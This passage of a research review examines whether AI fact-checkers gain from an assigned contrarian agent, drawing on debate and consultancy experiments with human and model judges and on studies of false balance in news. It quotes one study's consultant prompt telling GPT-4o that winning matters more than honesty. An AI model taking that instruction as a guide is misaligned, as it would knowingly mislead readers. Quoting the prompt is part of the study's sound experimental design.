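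The cases have known diagnoses, but the agents saw only a list of symptoms and could name any of more than 100 diseases. Many cases gave too little information to settle the diagnosis, so doubt was often appropriate. Accuracy reached 95% to 97% when the agents chose from a list of 30 diseases. Chang and Chang recommend MACI for problems with at least 20 possible answers and say that majority voting typically suffices when there are five or fewer. Claim verification usually has three or four possible verdicts.

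MACI also depends on a strong judge. The judge, a model from a different family, scores every argument, and those scores help decide which evidence enters the debate and how much weight each agent gets. Swapping one strong judge for another changed the winner in only 2 to 3 of 100 test cases. Chang and Chang warn that weaker judges may need larger panels, stricter thresholds and periodic human audits. In a climate fact-checker, a weak judge could let poor evidence through the filter that produced much of the benefit.

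The second test relates more directly to false balance. Two agents with opposing partisan framings rated the slant of 619 news articles on political scandals, a question without a settled answer. Compared with an unscheduled debate, MACI lowered ECE from 0.127 to 0.093 and the average distance from a neutral rating from 0.38 to 0.12. Chang and Chang interpret the smaller distance from neutral as a reduction in bias. On a settled scientific question, however, false balance would also score well on this measure, even though the correct verdict is far from neutral.

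### From several confidences to one

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that language-model judges' stated confidence also significantly exceeds their accuracy. An opponent could help by lowering that confidence, but scaling the numbers down would be a much easier first step. Agarwal and Khanna's confidence-weighted override rate does not show whether an opponent does better than scaling, because they did not measure the judge's confidence before the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges' ratings became better calibrated after debate and worse calibrated after consultancy.

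Systems without a single judge must combine the agents' ratings to report confidence. Counting how many agents agree is simple but unreliable. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of small models on difficult math and science questions. Debate raised agreement to as much as 90.1% while accuracy fell below the baselines. A dissenter could reduce agreement on wrong answers, but a contrarian would also reduce agreement on correct ones.

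Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, combined the ratings mathematically. If two agents with confidence $c_1$ and $c_2$ agree, and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is

$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

If two agents are each 80% confident in an answer, adding their log-odds gives a combined confidence of 94%. This is too high because debaters influence each other and often repeat the same evidence. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount between 0 and 1, fitted on separate questions. A discount of 0.5 would bring the two agents' combined confidence back to 80%. The discount improves calibration but doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so if debate lowers confidence equally in all answers, the discount can't help separate the right ones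 from the wrong ones.

They also compared ordinary debates with single models, using 30 pairs of open models. The table gives Brier scores for confidence ratings computed from token probabilities, after a final rescaling for each system.

| Benchmark | Single model | Debate on every question | Debate only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.147 |
| Stance detection (VAST) | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.210 |
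| Stance detection (EZStance) | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| Hate speech (HatEval) | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.242 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | 0.242 | 0.227 | 0.237 |

Debating every question made confidence less accurate on three benchmarks, including BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions are the closest to claim checking. Debating only when the agents disagreed made it more accurate on all five. BoolQ and MMLU have settled answers, while the stance and hate speech benchmarks are more open to interpretation. The agents in these debates were cooperative, so the comparison probably understates the harm that an agent assigned to always disagree could do.

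When two agents disagree, Elahi and colleagues' basic formula takes the answer of the more confident agent and lowers its odds of being right. A confidence of 80%, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. If $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the odds that the more confident and the less confident agent give their own answers, the system's odds $o$ and confidence $c$ are

$$o = \frac{o_1}{o_2}, \qquad c = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

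Suppose a mainstream agent is 97% sure of a settled claim and a contrarian rejects it. If the contrarian is 73% confident in its rejection, the average opening figure in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the system's confidence falls to 92%. If the contrarian is 83% confident, the average closing figure, the system's confidence falls to 87%. The contrarian can therefore lower the system's confidence further by becoming more confident, without offering new evidence.

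Elahi and colleagues calibrate each agent's ratings before combining them, but on settled claims this would create the opposite error, overconfidence. If the contrarian's record gave its answers a 3% chance of being right, the formula would count its objection as strong evidence for the mainstream answer and raise the system's confidence from 97% to 99.9%. The contrarian objects to every consensus claim, so confidence should stay at 97% unless its argument contains something that the other agents or the judge can check.

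## Studies with human judges and readers

People read the verdicts of fact-checking systems, and they may weigh an opponent's arguments differently than a model does. Two recent experiments asked members of the public to judge claims before and after reading debates between models. In every debate, one model defended the true answer and another defended a false one, as an assigned contrarian does when a claim is settled. But the participants started with many wrong answers, so the debates had many errors to correct. Older research on journalism and group decisions is closer to the case where a few dissenters face a large majority, although most of it did not involve language models.

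### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposing beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, tests whether debate helps people whose beliefs might bias their verdicts. The researchers recruited 68 judges in the United States from 650 survey respondents. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19. The other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

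The judges assessed 121 claims from Check-COVID, the benchmark that Chowdhury and colleagues used for their courtroom system. The researchers kept only claims whose wrong version would sound plausible to a non-expert. One such claim is that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of patients hospitalized with COVID-19. This selection favors claims that people find hard, so the results are weak evidence about claims that most readers already judge correctly.

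Each judge first gave a verdict of true or false and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could rely only on the arguments. The consultant's prompt included the words "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty."

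| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues to the judge. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones, a difference that Rahman and colleagues emphasize. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage could also be chance, since it is roughly one standard error with about 220 sessions per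 condition. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for it, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

The design also weakens the comparison, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were not much better at judging the claims beforehand (63.2% against 61.4%), but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

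Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The published figures imply that they switched from wrong to right almost equally often in the two formats, in about 15% of sessions. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came almost entirely from judges keeping answers that were already right.

The Brier score of the judges' confidence ratings followed the same pattern, improving from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsening from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Even after a debate, the judges did only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving a 50% rating. They remained overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

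### What the single-adviser comparison leaves out

Consultancy is a weak baseline for a fact-checker because the adviser is wrong about half the time by design, whereas a system that summarizes the evidence would not pick its conclusion at random. Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for right and wrong advisers, which allows a more informative comparison.

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
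|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the true verdict | 135 of 218 (61.9%) | 183 of 218 (83.9%) |
| One adviser, arguing for the false verdict | 140 of 230 (60.9%) | 86 of 230 (37.4%) |
| Debate between the two sides | 283 of 448 (63.2%) | 314 of 448 (70.1%) |

Judges who heard only the true side ended nearly 14 points more accurate than judges who heard a debate. By these figures, a lone adviser would have needed to be right about 70% of the time to match debate. In the Climinator experiment, GPT-4, working alone without documents, got 94% of the claims right. On claims like those, an adviser that argued for its own best answer would probably have served readers better than a debate. The 70% estimate is rough because different mixes of people judged the two formats, and because the adviser was arguing a case rather than summarizing evidence.

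A contrarian that nobody answers can mislead judges, as the row for the false adviser shows. When a mainstream judge was right and the lone adviser argued for the wrong verdict, the judge switched to the wrong answer in about 60% of sessions. In debates, where an advocate for the truth also spoke, mainstream judges gave up only about 13% of their right answers.

The two formats differ in whether the judge hears a rebuttal. Neither shows how readers would do with a neutral summary, and studies with other baselines are less favorable to debate. According to Carro and colleagues' review of the literature, early experiments found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions when they could not see the full text. They also describe an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024) in which debates between several model personas shifted people's beliefs no more than ordinary search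 results did. Those debates did help somewhat with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing views, among people especially prone to it.

### Models standing in for the judges

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, giving it personas based on each human participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

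Persona judges are poor substitutes for human readers in testing how people would react to a contrarian. In debates, a persona judge gave the same verdict as the person it imitated 66.1% of the time. A persona judge and a person with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with the humans slightly more often than the persona judges did, at 67.9%.

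The researchers also tested about 180 climate claims from a dataset called Climate-FEVER, but they used only model judges, so the study's evidence about people is limited to COVID-19. Debate again gave steadier verdicts than consultancy. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, debate sometimes improved on the answers the model gave without seeing any arguments. This is a modest result, though those answers are a fairer baseline than consultancy. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would score about 80%.

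### Unfamiliar discoveries

Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided practice effects by having each participant judge only one debate or consultancy. The study had 507 participants across five conditions. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments little known to the public, such as supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second and molecules built as mirror images of natural ones.

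Participants first chose between two general statements, for example, that humans have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements. In the same example, one said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the other said that the country funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable. After reading the two sides argue over the specific statements, participants chose again. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them.

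| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, true general belief at the start | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief at the start | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant and came mostly from people who had started with the false general belief. The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more errors to correct, and it finished only 9 points higher, a little more than one standard error.

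Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterward, which is not significantly above chance. The debate may have changed their general understanding of the topic, but the experiment is too small to show this.

Judges' average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 out of 100 after they read both sides in a debate, and from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy, even though accuracy did not improve in the consultancies. After a debate, confidence was a somewhat useful sign of accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who had read the same kind of debate, and found that 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts given with at least 75 points of confidence.

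### The break-even point for human judges

Both experiments report enough detail to calculate how often people abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones. The last column gives the starting accuracy above which these rates would lower accuracy overall.

| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges, COVID-19 claims | 13% | 43% | 76% |
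| Consultancy, mainstream judges, COVID-19 claims | 36% | 42% | 54% |
| Debate, unfamiliar discoveries | 11% | 35% | 77% |
| Consultancy, unfamiliar discoveries | 44% | 41% | 48% |

The results in the two debate rows are surprisingly close, given that they differ in subject, participants and debating models. At those rates, a reader who was right about 97% of settled claims would be right about 85% to 88% after reading a debate on every one.

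People would probably hold on to well-known facts more firmly than to the difficult claims in these studies, so the real loss should be smaller. How much smaller is unclear, because high confidence did little to stop judges from switching to the wrong answer. In the COVID-19 debates, 13.1% of the judges who were initially right and had rated their confidence at 70 or more switched, compared with 11.8% of those who had rated it below 40.

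Both experiments made people choose between true and false, without the option of "not enough information". They therefore cannot show whether people drift toward neutral verdicts, as language models do in debates on claim-verification benchmarks.

### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it was 45.8% before and 65.3% after. People who discussed a debate in a chat room of two to four participants were no more accurate after the discussion (62.2%) than before it (63.0%).

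Other participants discussed their debate with two language models, each assigned to defend one of the two statements. This is about the closest the study comes to including an assigned opponent in a human conversation. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

The panels made up entirely of models are more relevant to a system with a built-in contrarian. Each judge had instructions to answer from the perspective of a true or false general belief, but it could change its mind for sufficiently strong reasons. Panels of three or seven judges, with beliefs split 2–1 or 4–3, read a debate and then deliberated. A judge given a false belief is a milder version of an assigned contrarian because it may concede.

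In panels of three judges all running on Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. Minority judges who had been given the true belief switched away from the right answer more often than those given the false belief switched to it.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who abandoned the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
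|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges on mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges on mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Mixed panels showed the reverse pattern, though the reversal was statistically significant only with seven judges. Deliberation raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered that of the single-model panels. Carro and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the gain to the mixture of models alone, because each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona. They suggest that the single-model panels may have done worse because false positions are more persuasive among similar judges, or because the models are less likely to give up an implanted false belief than a true one.

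Requiring agreement lowered accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during deliberation on panels where two judges held the true belief and one held the false belief. This setup resembles a fact-checker that includes a contrarian among its judges and requires a unanimous verdict. A contrarian that argues before an independent judge, as in Climinator, does not vote and so cannot block agreement.

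### False balance in the news

None of these experiments asked people what they thought scientists believe. Someone can reach the right verdict and still get the impression that experts are split. Journalism researchers have studied that impression for more than twenty years, mainly in coverage of climate change.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, analyzed articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They concluded that the norm of balanced reporting had helped to make popular discussion diverge from scientific discussion. According to a ScienceBlog summary, 78% of articles gave "balanced" coverage of what to do about warming, describing courses of action from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory.

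Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, gives a reason to treat that figure with care. It accepts that the study found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that the study mixes what the science says with what should be done. Whether governments should make emission cuts mandatory is partly a question of values, so an article that gives several answers need not be misleading. The same distinction matters for a fact-checker. An assigned opponent could be reasonable for a claim about the best climate policy but mislead readers about the cause of recent warming.

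Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* reports a later study by Maxwell Boykoff, which found that by 2005 and 2006 balanced coverage in the same papers had declined so far that they no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus. A system that assigns a contrarian to every climate claim would revive a practice those papers had largely given up.

### What opposing comments do to readers

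An analysis of articles can show what newspapers printed, but not how readers interpreted it. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, directly tested the effect of false balance on readers, using a design that made it hard for any effect to appear.

Participants saw a table that counted the opinions on a panel of experts. Depending on the study, it showed how many film critics had given a movie a positive, mixed or negative review, or how many economists agreed with, were uncertain about or disagreed with a statement about the economy. A control group saw only the table. The "balance" group also read one comment from each side, and knew that the researcher had selected them that way. The comments added nothing to the counts in the table, so both groups should have perceived the same amount of agreement.

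People in the balance group, who read opposing comments, distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided. They perceived less agreement overall, and were less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people in this group were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

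Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, and did not ask for their own opinions on the issue. His experiments tested whether the effect exists rather than why, but he suggests four possible causes, and each has a counterpart in a debate between models:

- **Poor allowance for selection.** People may not discount a comment enough when they know that someone chose it because it disagrees. If so, labeling an agent as an assigned contrarian may not stop readers from taking it for a typical skeptic.
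- **Splitting into two.** Two opposing comments may lead people to think of the experts as two camps and to drift toward an even split. A debate with one agent on each side has the same form, as in the one-to-one version of Climinator.
- **A feeling of conflict.** Disagreement may lower confidence generally, whatever the merits of each side.
- **Dilution.** Comments that seem to cancel out may weaken the influence of the count beside them.

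Lower confidence is sometimes justified. Koehler cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw arguments from both sides of a legal case were less confident in their predictions than people who saw one side, even when their predictions were more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate likewise gained less confidence than people who heard a lone adviser, and they ended up somewhat more accurate. A second voice does harm when readers already have a good summary of expert opinion, as Koehler's participants did, and the second voice leads them to give that summary less weight.

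Earlier studies of news articles are less consistent. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues, whose work Koehler reviews, gave people articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Readers of the balanced versions perceived more disagreement and less certainty among experts. Corbett and Durfee (2004) found that mentioning studies with opposite results reliably affected perceived certainty, but a comment from a dissenting expert did not. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another. If Corbett and Durfee's result carries over to fact-checking, a contrarian that retrieves and cites opposing studies could distort readers' impressions more than one that only objects.

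### Telling readers where the evidence lies

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist presents the dissenting view but also says which view most experts hold. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both recommend a version of it. Koehler's experiments cast doubt on this remedy, because the opposing comments still had an effect even though the tables stated the exact distribution of opinion.

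A Northwestern University study found that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on problems such as climate change (*Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science*, 2022). A second account from the university, *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, reports that this happened whatever the source of the contrarian view. Participants gave less weight to climate-change deniers when they read a statement that emphasized the broad consensus among experts.

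These findings are compatible. The Northwestern result suggests that a clear statement of consensus reduces a dissenter's influence, and Koehler's suggests that some of that influence remains. The Northwestern account concerns how much weight people gave to deniers, while Koehler asked how far experts agreed. For a fact-checker, the safest reading is that any transcript that includes a contrarian should be accompanied by a sentence such as "nearly all climate scientists accept this claim", and that this sentence will not undo all of the contrarian's effect.

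These studies leave open whether a transcript of models arguing has the same effect as two quoted experts. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues recorded verdicts and confidence, but not how much readers thought scientists agreed. Readers might discount a model's objection because no scientist is making it, or they might equally take a fluent contrarian's argument as a summary of what real skeptics say.

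Koehler's design would suit this question. One group of readers would see the verdict on a settled claim and the share of scientists who accept it, and a second would see the same page with the debate transcript added. A third group could read a transcript in which a neutral agent replaces the contrarian. Each group would then estimate how far scientists agree. Until someone runs such a test, a designer can avoid much of the risk by keeping the transcript for auditors and publishing only the verdict, the evidence and the state of expert opinion.

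### Assigned and sincere dissent

Managers and psychologists assigned people to disagree long before language models existed. These devil's advocates are meant to protect groups from groupthink, in which the wish to agree overrides critical evaluation. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that devil's advocates help a group less than people who sincerely disagree. Schwenk's meta-analysis (1990) is more favorable to devil's advocacy.

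The two are easier to reconcile if they answer different questions, since assigned dissent may be better than no dissent and still worse than genuine dissent. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists three limitations of assigning a person to dissent. The person often has no genuine dissenting perspective, may suffer socially for challenging powerful members, and cannot accurately represent objections that others keep to themselves. A language model avoids the social consequences, but the other two limitations apply to it at least as strongly, because it argues what its prompt requires and has no access to what quiet members think unless they tell it.

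Lee and colleagues tested a GPT-4o devil's advocate in 24 groups of four people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, and the seniors had a say in whether the junior received a bonus. Each group discussed two workplace decisions by text chat for 20 minutes each, one with the model and one without AI. In half the groups, the model posted a counterargument every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the junior could also send private objections to the model, which rephrased them and posted them as its own.

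| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Model as devil's advocate | Model also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when an AI played devil's advocate, and one said that it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. It had little effect on the outcome, since the groups' final choices followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across the study. The choices had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether opposition improved anyone's judgment. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI, so the averages are quite uncertain.

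The relay failed because the seniors could not tell the juniors' sincere dissent from the model's routine objections. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. Juniors who had expected the model to get their views heard watched the group pass over their points. An agent that objects routinely can teach people to ignore objections, including the ones that deserve attention. An editor who reads a fact-checker's output every day could likewise learn to ignore a contrarian that challenges every verdict, and might then miss the rare claim on which it was right.

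A model can also help a group without opposing it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with decisions that had a correct answer. Of 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 decided correctly (32.6%). With a language model as facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same whether the model worked with individuals or the whole group. The gain did not depend on anyone defending an assigned position, but the experiment had no devil's-advocate condition, so it doesn't show which role works better.
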